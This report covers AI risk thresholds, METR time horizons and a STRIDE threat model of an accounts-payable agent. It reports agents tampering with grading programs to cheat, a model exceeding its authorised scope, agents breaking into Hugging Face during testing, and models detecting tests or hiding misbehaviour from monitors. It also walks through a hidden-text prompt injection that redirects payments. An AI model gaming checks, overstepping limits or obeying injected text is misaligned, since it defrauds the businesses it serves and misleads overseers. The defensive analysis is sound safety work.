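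In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated an acceleration factor below 2. METR, which saw an unredacted copy, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they hadn't.

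METR's wider investigation didn't settle the matter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The trigger of 2 is well inside that range. METR did conclude that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

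On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold.

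These statements are compatible, but they fit poorly with the idea that a threshold applies to an individual model. Anthropic crossed this one without identifying a model that had crossed it. This makes parts of the policy hard to apply. For example, external review of a heavily redacted risk report is mandatory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic judges to be over the threshold.

Using forecasts makes sense when the evidence arrives late, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it, and Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing forecasts of future models' scores. The filing also didn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind or when it expected them.

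Meeting the threshold didn't require a halt. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development work and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to improve its internal search for jailbreaks until that search outperforms the outsiders it pays to find them. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report from shortly before the announcement that Anthropic was considering a policy change to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

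### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had begun to revise its framework and had added monitoring that increased computing costs by about 20%. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI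 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

Under OpenAI's framework, a "Critical" rating requires safeguards but doesn't require the company to withhold the model. This design is defensible. A blanket ban would also deny the model to people who defend computer systems, and restricting one dangerous ability at the source protects customers who can't test for it, such as an accounts department that rents Astra to read invoices and has no need to know how well it can break into a power grid.

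OpenAI has a conflict of interest, because it measures the ability, designs the safeguards and decides whether they are good enough, while hoping to sell the model. The threshold can also be applied too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, weeks before the company placed any model at the Critical level. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but only after somebody recognises that the model is Critical.

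### What time horizons measure

Developers and regulators would find thresholds easier to apply if they could measure general autonomous ability with one number. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt. METR collects tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and times skilled people doing them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

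Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is 50%.

A ten-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though the model itself may finish in twenty minutes. The figure does not measure how long anyone lets an agent run unattended, so it has little to do with autonomy as a design decision. It also has no direct link to a particular harm, since a model could be excellent at long programming jobs and still fail a bank's identity check.

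Cheating makes even this number hard to establish. An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the program that marks its work. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's May 2026 observation that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, often in elaborate ways that METR thought wouldn't occur to people.

In June METR had to decide how to score such attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimated that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, the gap represents about a year and a half of progress.

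If a regulator had set a trigger at 40 hours, a typical working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it under the first scoring rule and above it under the other two. None of these rules is clearly right. An attempt in which the agent cheats doesn't show whether it can do the task. Leaving out those attempts changes the mix of tasks, because agents cheat most on hard ones. Counting cheating as failure also treats it as incompetence, even though finding and exploiting a weakness in the test environment is an ability that should worry anyone concerned about containment.

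The two larger figures are also questionable because METR warns, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A horizon of 270 hours, nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, comes from extending the curve far past most of the data.

OpenAI has since suggested a different measure. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company proposed around the start of December that all developers share a series of capability limits and prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI would define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower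 perplexity means better prediction.

Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute during training, before anyone gives the model tools, and an agent can't raise its score by tampering with a task. But perplexity isn't tied to any harm or to the ability needed to cause it, so using it skips the first two steps of setting a threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those techniques account for much of what makes a model useful as an agent. Outsiders can't currently verify OpenAI's values, which come from internal code. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and would have to rely mostly on those to detect specific dangers.

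### When a little help is enough

Even a well-run test can understate a model's risk if the model has to pass it without help. Feng and colleagues object that developers' frameworks treat success at an autonomous task as all or nothing. They give the example of two agents that make money, one of which needs a single easy approval while the other needs none. The first agent fails an unaided test, though it is about as risky as the second.

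Suppose, for example, that a model can complete every step of AISI's replication scenario except passing a cloud provider's identity check. It would score zero on a test of the full sequence, but a criminal could remove the only obstacle in a few minutes by supplying a stolen passport. A developer that reported only the zero would understate the danger.

The objection doesn't defeat capability thresholds, because developers can change the tests. They could let a person help the model and record how much help it needed, how much skill the help took, and whether a careful person would have refused to give it. A model that needs a virologist's advice at every step is very different from one that needs somebody to click "approve" on a rented server. Anthropic's weapons thresholds already work somewhat like this, since they are based on what people with a given level of training or resources could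 do with a model's assistance. Its automated-R&D threshold also includes acceleration from humans and AI working together. The unaided standard is most misleading in replication tests and others where the model is supposed to act alone.

### Thresholds on behaviour

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do, but an agent's safety also depends on what it tends to do. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported in September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised.

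OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but held back its successor, and capability alone can hardly explain the difference. Astra was already at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the top of OpenAI's scale. A rule based only on dangerous capabilities would probably have treated the two models alike, although the successor was apparently less likely to stay within its limits.

OpenAI has since considered models' behaviour more regularly in its decisions. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. The company also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. During research, when it is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring and gives frontier models no live internet access. It relies more on good behaviour later, when the model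 has wider access.

A behavioural threshold can miss rare bad behaviour. If a model stays within its authority in all 3,000 test runs, a developer can be 95% confident that it exceeds its authority in fewer than one in 1,000 runs. At that rate, a model that performs a million tasks a day would exceed its authority about 1,000 times a day. Most of those cases might be trivial, such as opening a file it didn't need, but a few might be serious.

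Anthropic also warns that models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its assessment may underestimate how often models recognise a test. Developers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning if that reasoning is informative, but cheating is harder to catch when the model does not mention it. OpenAI therefore also evaluates how reliably its monitors can detect bad behaviour.

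The reliability of evidence about a model's behaviour depends partly on what the model can do. Anthropic argues in its report that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. If the first claim were false, the second would be harder to trust, because a model that was good at concealment could pass the tests meant to reveal its tendencies.

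An ordinary customer can run a basic test of whether an agent respects its limits, though not a test for bioweapons knowledge. The company with the accounts-payable agent could leave a fake administrator password in a folder the agent reads, then give it an invoice that the payment system refuses to pay. The agent should report the problem to the clerk. If it tries the password instead, the company learns that the agent may overstep its limits, which it could not have learned from any capability score.

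## A STRIDE analysis of an agent, step by step

Leaving a fake password for the accounts-payable agent tests only one way it might go wrong. The company needs a list of the others before it can decide what else to test and which limits to set. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends basing an agent's test scenarios on a threat model, and STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types, is a common way to list the threats. For this agent it produces 44 candidate threats, about eight of which deserve close attention.

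### The six categories

In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) proposed STRIDE for all of Microsoft's product teams. The paper appeared in an internal journal and, according to *20 Years of STRIDE*, did not become public for more than a decade. It defines a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that could have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. A vulnerability is a flaw that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw.

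Accidents therefore count as threats. If a bug makes the agent pay the same invoice twice, the double payment belongs in the threat model even though nobody attacked the agent. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), which applies STRIDE to a standard way of connecting models to tools, likewise includes malfunctions caused by two programs expecting different data formats.

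Each category is the failure of a property that a secure system should have. The definitions in this table are close to those Shostack (2007) gave Microsoft's developers in *STRIDE chart*.

| Category | Property it violates | Meaning | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Posing as someone or something else | A criminal emails an invoice in a vendor's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code without authority | False bank details end up in the agent's memory |
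| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (being able to prove who did what) | Denying an action | The clerk denies approving a payment, and the log can't settle the matter |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone with no right to see it | The agent writes one vendor's prices in the reference line of a payment to another |
| Denial of service | Availability | Stopping or slowing a service | Thousands of junk invoices keep the agent from paying real ones |
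| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining abilities without permission | A stranger's email causes the agent to make a payment |

People who adapt STRIDE to AI define its categories differently. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), tampering means secretly running an altered model in place of the original. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) uses the word for poisoning a model or its training data, and *The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) uses it for altering messages or an agent's state in transit. A company that rents its model can do little about poisoned training data except question its supplier, but it can protect its own messages and records. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* also includes spending beyond an assigned budget in elevation of privilege, which makes its version of that category useful for any agent that handles money.

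### Drawing the system

A STRIDE analysis normally starts with a data-flow diagram. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, reports that a typical one has between 10 and 150 elements. The accounts-payable agent needs only 13:

- **Two outside parties:** the vendor, who emails invoices, and the clerk, who approves large payments. The clerk is an employee but counts as outside because the software doesn't control what a person does.
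- **Two processes:** the agent, and the payment service, which is the program that sends the money.
- **Three data stores:** the purchase orders, the agent's memory and the audit log.
- **Six flows:** invoices from the vendor to the agent, lookups from the agent to the purchase orders, notes between the agent and its memory, payment requests from the agent to the payment service, approval requests from the payment service to the clerk, and records from the agent to the audit log.

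The diagram shows outside parties as rectangles, processes as circles, and stores as pairs of parallel lines. A single arrow represents each flow and any reply to it, starting from the side that makes the request. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* (2020) recommends drawing arrows this way because it makes threats easier to think of later.

Hernan, Lambert and colleagues offer some rules in *Threat Modeling* for finding gaps in a diagram. One is that data can't come from nowhere or disappear, so every store needs somebody who writes to it and somebody who reads it. This diagram has two gaps, since it shows nobody creating the purchase orders and nobody reading the audit log. The missing buyer is tolerable if another team has analysed the purchasing system, but the missing reader is more worrying, because a log that nobody reads won't reveal a fraud. The company should find out whether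 anybody checks it.

The next step is to draw the trust boundaries as dotted lines. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* advises developers to expect an attacker's first foothold at these boundaries. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* draws them between networks. For this agent, that would mean one line between the internet and the company, with the agent and the payment service both on the trusted side.

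That would be a mistake, because text from strangers can influence what the agent does. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes prompt injection through outside content as a mismatch of authority, in which a source with no right to direct the agent directs it anyway. The payment service shouldn't trust a request just because it comes from inside the company. The diagram therefore needs three boundaries:

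1. Between the vendor and the agent, where outside text enters.
2. Between the agent with its memory on one side, and the purchase orders, payment service and audit log on the other.
3. Between the payment service and the clerk, who can authorise payments that the software can't make alone.

Five of the six flows cross a boundary, the exception being the flow between the agent and its memory. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), an analysis of a healthcare assistant with eight trust boundaries, treated flows that cross a boundary as possible attack paths and assumed that flows within one were secure. Here, that assumption would exclude from the analysis the flow through which false bank details reach the agent's memory. Hernan and colleagues would spend less effort on a similar flow in their own example than on an exposed one, but they would still examine it, because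 anything can fail and the boundary might be in the wrong place.

### Listing the candidate threats

Microsoft's teams at first found threats by brainstorming around the diagram. Shostack says this may work for experts, but even they had trouble repeating the results or knowing whether the list was complete. The company replaced it with a rule called STRIDE per element, which specifies the categories that apply to each kind of element. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* explains the reasons:

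- An outside party gets two categories, spoofing and repudiation. Someone can pose as a person, and a person can deny having done something, but it makes little sense to talk of elevating a human being's privileges within the software.
- A process gets all six.
- A data store gets tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. It holds data and has no privileges of its own to elevate. A log also gets repudiation, because it is the evidence of who did what, and an attacker may flood it or delete entries to destroy that evidence.
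- A flow gets tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

The two outside parties have two categories each, which gives 4 candidate threats, and the two processes have six each, which gives 12. The purchase orders and memory have three each and the log has four, which gives 10. The six flows have three each, which gives 18. The total is 44. Each row of this table lists its threats in STRIDE order.

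| Part of the system | Candidate threats | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Someone poses as the vendor; the vendor denies sending an invoice | 2 |
| Clerk | Someone uses the clerk's login; the clerk denies approving a payment | 2 |
| Agent | An impostor uses its credentials; someone alters its instructions; nobody can establish who caused a payment; it reveals confidential prices; junk email stalls it; outside text directs its payments | 6 |
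| Payment service | A fake service collects payment requests; someone changes the $5,000 limit; the service can't show who requested a payment; it exposes account numbers; it stops working; it makes payments that should have needed approval | 6 |
| Purchase orders | Someone adds a false order to match a false invoice; a competitor reads the prices; the database is unavailable | 3 |
| Memory | Someone plants false bank details; notes about a dispute leak; junk notes crowd out useful ones | 3 |
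| Audit log | Someone alters entries; entries are too vague to settle a dispute; the log exposes payment details; it fills up and stops recording | 4 |
| Six flows | On each, someone alters, reads or blocks the data | 18 |

The total doesn't measure how dangerous the agent is. Drawing each request and reply as separate arrows would add several flows, with three candidate threats each, without making the agent any less safe. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* describes a tiny diagram that yields at least 18 threats, and comments that many or most of them aren't meaningful. The list is meant to make someone consider each possibility, and most of the work is deciding which ones matter.

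The same article claims that people can produce competent threat models this way with relatively little training, but *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) says that methods like STRIDE take significant manual effort and expert knowledge. Each seems right about a different part of the job. Anyone could fill in the table above from the diagram, but someone who had never heard of prompt injection would probably have put the agent and the payment service on the same side of the trust boundary.

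The rule is also a generalisation from experience. According to Shostack, it came from two Microsoft employees' unpublished analysis of software flaws, and it focuses on the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issued updates. He expected other organisations to extend or replace it. Nobody designed it for language models, so a team can add any threat that the rule leaves out.

Generic entries such as "someone alters the data" also need to be turned into specific attacks. Hernan and colleagues do this with lists of known attacks. In their example, a company collects sales reports from its staff, and a question on one list helps them find an attack they had overlooked, in which a salesperson submits the same report twice to win a trip to Hawaii. Similarly, a vendor could email one invoice twice to the accounts-payable agent. The agent has to check whether it has already paid, and if it relies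 on a note in memory, a missing note could lead to a second payment.

### Ranking the threats

A common way to rank threats is to multiply likelihood by impact. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rate each from 1 to 5 and call a score of 20 or more critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and below 6 low. They tested this on a chatbot that read customer emails, running each of 50 malicious prompts against it three times. Before they added safeguards, 80% of the attacks succeeded, and they scored the threat of prompt injection at 4 × 5 = 20, which is critical. They then stripped formatting from retrieved documents and put markers around emails to show that they were data. The success rate fell to 15% and the score to 2 × 5 = 10, which is medium.

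This is weak evidence about agents in general, since it comes from one sandboxed chatbot built on a small and now old model. But even if we accept the results, "medium" is too reassuring. Attacks hidden in retrieved documents still succeeded 10% of the time after the safeguards were added. If each attempt were independent, a criminal who sent 20 such emails would have an 88% chance of at least one success, which is another reason to limit the damage one success can do.

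Shostack had a similar complaint about DREAD, a scoring method Microsoft once added to its threat modelling. DREAD produced numbers without defining their scales, which could make a judgement look like a calculation. The earlier objection to multiplying ranks in agent risk scores also applies to DREAD.

For the accounts-payable agent, it is simpler to consider whether a stranger could cause the harm just by sending email, and how much money could leave before anybody noticed. Threats that would help a thief avoid detection also deserve a high place. The head of accounts should take part in this discussion, since *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* points out that developers often lack the business knowledge to judge what a loss would mean. These eight threats seem the most important:

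| Threat | Element and category | Safeguard | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone poses as a vendor and sends a false invoice | Vendor, spoofing | Pay only invoices that match an open purchase order | The criminal may know about a real order |
| 2. Hidden text in an invoice directs the agent's payments | Agent, elevation of privilege | The payment service pays only accounts on a verified vendor list, which the agent can't edit | The agent may still pay a real vendor too much |
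| 3. Someone plants false bank details in the agent's memory | Memory, tampering | Stop keeping bank details there | False notes on other subjects may still mislead the agent |
| 4. Many small payments avoid the clerk | Payment service, elevation of privilege | Cap unapproved payments at $20,000 a day | The company may lose up to $20,000 a day |
| 5. An impostor requests payments with the agent's credentials | Agent, spoofing | Use credentials that expire when each job ends | A thief can use them until then, within the cap |
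| 6. The clerk sees false or incomplete payment details | Approval flow, tampering | The payment service supplies the account number and its history | The clerk may approve without reading them |
| 7. A flood of invoices just over $5,000 overwhelms the clerk | Approval flow, denial of service | Set aside invoices with no matching order before they reach the clerk | Some real invoices will be late |
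| 8. Someone who controls the agent alters the audit log | Audit log, tampering | The payment service writes the log, and the agent has no write access | The log shows what the company paid, but not why |

The safeguards for threats 5 and 8 follow the Australian Signals Directorate's recommendations to replace long-lived credentials with ones that expire after the job, and to deny agents write access to logs. None of the eight safeguards depends on the model detecting an attack. A filter for malicious text might still be worth having, but the company would be unwise to rely on it.

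### Following one invoice

*A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents while they run, uses almost exactly the second threat as an example. An attacker puts hidden instructions in a normal-looking invoice, and a financial assistant replaces the vendor's bank account number with the attacker's. In the accounts-payable agent's original design, before any of the new safeguards, this could happen as follows:

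1. A criminal who knows about a real order sends an invoice for $4,800 in the vendor's name. White text on a white background says that the vendor has changed banks and gives a new account number.
2. The agent's scaffolding extracts all the text in the file, including the part that no human reader would notice, and passes it to the model.
3. The model treats the hidden text as an instruction. It saves the new account number in memory as the vendor's usual account.
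4. The agent matches the invoice to the purchase order and requests a payment of $4,800 to that account.
5. The payment service sees valid credentials and an amount below $5,000, so it pays.
6. The agent records that it has paid an invoice matching an open order, which is true.

The false note can also redirect later payments to the real vendor, including large ones that the clerk approves.

This attack fits four of the six categories. The criminal poses as the vendor, which is spoofing. The false note in memory is tampering, in which Kohnfelder and Garg include "causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly". The criminal gets to use the agent's authority to pay, which is elevation of privilege. The log makes it hard to establish who really caused the payment, which is a repudiation problem.

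Overlap like this is normal. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* says that STRIDE is not a rigorous classification, and Hernan and colleagues tell readers not to worry too much about the terminology. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents, which would at least give prompt injection an obvious category.

The choice of category can still do harm if a team stops at the first one that fits, because each category suggests a different safeguard. A team that files the attack under spoofing will probably work on verifying email senders, which won't help if the criminal has broken into the vendor's real mailbox. A team that files it under tampering may protect the memory, but the model could put the false account number into a payment request without saving it first. Elevation of privilege is the most useful label here because it leads the team to ask who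 has authority to decide where the money goes.

Whoever wrote the email should not be able to direct the agent's payments. The agent acts as a confused deputy because it uses the company's authority to make a payment that a criminal requested. Kohnfelder and Garg describe an older version of the same flaw, in which a server carries out a privileged operation for a user who has no right to it. The standard remedy for servers is to take on the user's permissions while handling the request, so that the server can do only what the user could do.

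That remedy won't work unchanged for an agent that pays bills. Vendors have no permission to take money from the company's account, so an agent with a vendor's permissions could never pay anyone. But the company can limit which payment details come from the email. The email may supply the invoice number and amount, which the payment service checks against the purchase order. The account number comes only from the verified vendor list. An employee adds or changes an entry on that list after phoning the vendor on a number the company already had.

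*A2AS* suggests four other controls. Two change the model's input, by putting tags around the invoice and by telling the model to treat outside text with suspicion. They may reduce the number of successful attacks, but the company can't rely on them because, as David C points out, a language model doesn't keep instructions and data apart. The other two would still work if the model were completely fooled. One restricts the agent to reading, so it can't schedule a payment. The other requires a person to confirm sensitive values such as bank accounts.

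*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) splits tampering in two in its STRIDE analysis, because an attacker's data crosses one boundary when the software assembles the model's prompt and another when the software runs a tool. In the invoice example, the tags act at the first boundary and the vendor list acts at the second, so the company can still stop the payment if the tags fail.

Digital signatures would not prevent this fraud. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of Google's protocol for payments by agents, notes that signed authorisations protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that led to it, so a payment can be valid without being what the user wanted. Adapala and Alugubelly assume that signatures leave no residual risk of repudiation, but here a signature would prove only that the agent requested the payment, which nobody disputes. The company would still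 need to find out which email caused the payment.

### What repeated payments could cost

Suppose the verified vendor list is not yet in place and the criminal finds wording that works. The $5,000 limit applies to each payment separately, so twenty invoices of $5,000 in one day would cost the company $100,000, and the clerk would never receive an approval request. A criminal who wanted $50,000 would therefore send ten invoices for $5,000 instead of one large one.

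With a daily cap of $20,000 on payments that nobody has approved, the payment service would make four of those payments and hold the other sixteen for the clerk. That day's loss couldn't exceed $20,000 unless the clerk approved more. Like the $5,000 limit, the cap is reliable only if the payment service enforces it.

The cap limits only the daily loss, so the total still depends on how quickly someone notices. This table assumes that the criminal sends twenty $5,000 invoices every working day and that the clerk approves none of the held payments.

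| Limits in place | Loss after one day | Loss after five days |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per payment | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| $5,000 per payment and $20,000 per day | $20,000 | $100,000 |

A company that reconciles its accounts once a week could therefore lose $100,000 even with the cap. Checking every evening would cut that to $20,000. The maximum loss is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before someone can stop the payments, and it may be cheaper to shorten the delay than to lower the cap.

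The cap also has to fit the company's usual bills. In a month with 360 small invoices and 20 working days, the agent pays 18 invoices a day. If the invoices average $1,000, the daily total is $18,000 and the cap rarely matters. If they average $2,000, the total is $36,000, and the clerk has to review nearly half of it. Most of those requests would be harmless, and people who review mostly harmless requests start approving them without looking.

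A cap also creates a new threat. A criminal who got four false invoices paid early would use up the day's allowance, and every genuine bill after that would have to wait for the clerk. This is a form of denial of service, and the team should add it to the list.

A threshold on a single action is therefore a poor guide to risk unless something also limits how often the agent can repeat the action. Outside accounting, too, an agent that may delete one file without asking can empty a folder, and one that may email one customer can email all of them. For each action an agent can take alone, a company needs to know the worst result of taking it once, how many times the agent could repeat it before a person could intervene, and whether those repetitions together should require approval.

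Payment size may also be the wrong basis for the threshold. A $4,000 payment to an account the vendor has used for years carries little risk of theft, because even a mistaken payment goes to a known business that can return it. A $50 payment to a new account is more suspicious, since a criminal might use it to test whether the trick works. It would be more useful for the clerk to check changes of account than large payments to familiar ones. With a verified vendor list, the company could probably raise the $5,000 limit for established accounts and still be safer than before.

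### Completing the threat model

The threat model is complete when, for every threat on the list, the company has put a safeguard in place, a named person has accepted the risk, or the company has dropped the function that created the threat. This is stricter than Shostack's test, under which threat modelling can be finished once the team is tracking the problems. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) describes a similar process, which continues until the team has addressed every STRIDE category for each element.

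Shostack lists four responses to a threat in order of preference. The best is to redesign the system to remove or reduce the threat, as when the payment service takes over writing the log. The second is to use standard safeguards, such as access controls, whose weaknesses people already understand. The third, which calls for caution, is for the team to invent its own safeguard, such as a filter for malicious invoices. The last is to accept the risk.

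Removing a function is often easier than protecting it. Once the verified vendor list exists, the agent has no reason to store bank details in its memory, so the company can stop it from doing so and remove the third threat. Removing the whole memory would eliminate six of the original 44 candidate threats, three for the memory store and three for its data flow. But the agent would lose its record of past disputes and might pay a bill that the company was contesting.

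A team that accepts a risk should give a reason and name an owner. Kohnfelder and Garg allowed teams to leave some denial-of-service threats unaddressed, because protecting against them can be very hard, but expected teams to identify each one and explain the decision. The company might reasonably accept that the agent will sometimes be out of service for a day, since the clerk can pay urgent bills by hand. The Australian Signals Directorate wants an organisation's policies to define who owns the risks of its agents. The company could still lose $20,000 a day, and the owner of that risk should be someone with authority over that much money, such as the head of accounts, rather than the engineer who built the agent.

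The 36 less important candidates also need an answer, though one line is often enough. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* lists the STRIDE threats it excluded and the reason for each, so that readers can challenge the exclusions. For example, "A competitor reads the purchase orders: only four employees and the agent have access, and the agent can't send email" would be adequate, but it would need revising if somebody gave the agent a tool for sending email.

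Safeguards can change the diagram, which means repeating part of the analysis. The verified vendor list is a new data store, and the payment service needs a new flow to read it. Each adds three candidate threats, so the total rises from 44 to 50. One of the new threats is serious because whoever can edit the vendor list can redirect every payment. The company might require two employees to approve each change to the list.

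Someone then has to check that the document matches the real system. Shostack's checks include whether the diagram reflects the final code and whether each threat has a safeguard. At Microsoft, individuals had to sign off that the trust boundaries were complete and the model accurate. To test the daily cap, the company could send twenty $5,000 invoices through a test copy of the system and confirm that it pays only four. The head of accounts would then sign to accept the remaining risk of losing $20,000 a day. If nobody with the authority to accept that loss will sign, the cap is too high, and the company should lower it or have the clerk approve every payment.

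## What STRIDE misses and what other methods add

A signature on the accounts-payable agent's threat model covers only the threats the team thought of. In two classroom studies of STRIDE, teams on average missed between 38% and 69% of the threats the researchers believed they could have found. Both studies used ordinary software, and agents raise further problems that STRIDE's six categories do little to help teams think of. Researchers have proposed several newer methods for finding these problems, but few have been seriously tested.

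### How much people find with STRIDE

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) observed 57 master's students over three years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a newspaper publisher's online system, working from about 50 pages of documentation. Each team drew a data-flow diagram, matched its elements to the STRIDE categories, looked up possible threats in a published catalogue and wrote up the ones that applied. Teams took an average of 25 person-hours each.

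The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including time spent writing. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct (precision), but it found only 36% of the threats that applied (recall). The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 wrong ones, and missed 39. One team found 53 and missed 2, but also reported 15 wrong ones. Another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer didn't find more, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

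In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Their precision was 76% and their recall 31%.

Two of the researchers set the ground truth by deciding which catalogue entries applied to the system. They marked the reports separately and settled the few disagreements by discussion, except in the third year, when only one of them marked the reports. A "missed threat" is therefore an applicable catalogue entry for which the team gave no example. All missed threats count equally, however serious, and threats outside the catalogue don't count at all. The study is good evidence about how thoroughly people apply STRIDE, but it can't show what STRIDE itself leaves out.

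The exercise can be useful despite its low recall. Before using STRIDE, all four third-year teams had assumed that the system would somehow check who its users were. Afterwards they specified strong passwords, expiring sessions and monitoring for suspicious logins. This is the kind of improvement one would hope to see, but a study of four teams with no comparison group can't prove that STRIDE caused it.

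In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) had 110 master's students analyse a home-monitoring system. Fourteen teams used STRIDE per element, the rule that produced the 44 candidate threats for the accounts-payable agent. Thirteen used STRIDE per interaction, in which a team examines connected elements together, such as the agent and the payment service it sends a request to.

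| Average per team | Per element | Per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 |
| Wrong threats | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Missed threats | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 62% | 49% |

The percentages are averages of each team's score, so they can't be calculated exactly from the counts above. Of the differences in speed, precision and recall, only the difference in recall was statistically significant. Tuma prepared a separate answer key for each team because each team had drawn its own diagram.

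These students' reported rate is more than twice that in the earlier study, but the two rates are probably in different units. The 2015 teams added up person-hours, while the 2018 teams seem to have recorded clock time during a four-hour class. With about four people in a team, 4.35 threats an hour is roughly one per person-hour.

Professionals might do better than students, and the number of threats found may be the wrong measure. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that puts risk first, in two industrial case studies. With either method, participants found the same number of threats in the time available, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results. A team with one afternoon for the accounts-payable agent should probably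 start with the ways money could leave the company rather than work through all 13 elements in order.

### Threat models written by AI

A language model can go through a long checklist that a person would find tedious, but there is little controlled evidence on complete threat models written by AI. Some tests cover only the smaller task of sorting known threats into the STRIDE categories. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best of five models, all now old, reached 72% accuracy on threats to 5G mobile networks. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on a similar task. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to make them reliable for threat modelling.

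Finding a threat matters more than sorting it into the right STRIDE category. The hidden-text attack on the accounts-payable agent fits four of the six categories, so a model could give it an "incorrect" label and still have helped by finding it.

*ThreatForest* (2026) comes closer to the real task. Its AI agents read a system's code and write attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into the steps needed to reach it. A panel of language models scored the trees. The paper acknowledges that these models can share the blind spots of the agents that wrote the trees, and it didn't measure how often the system invented threats.

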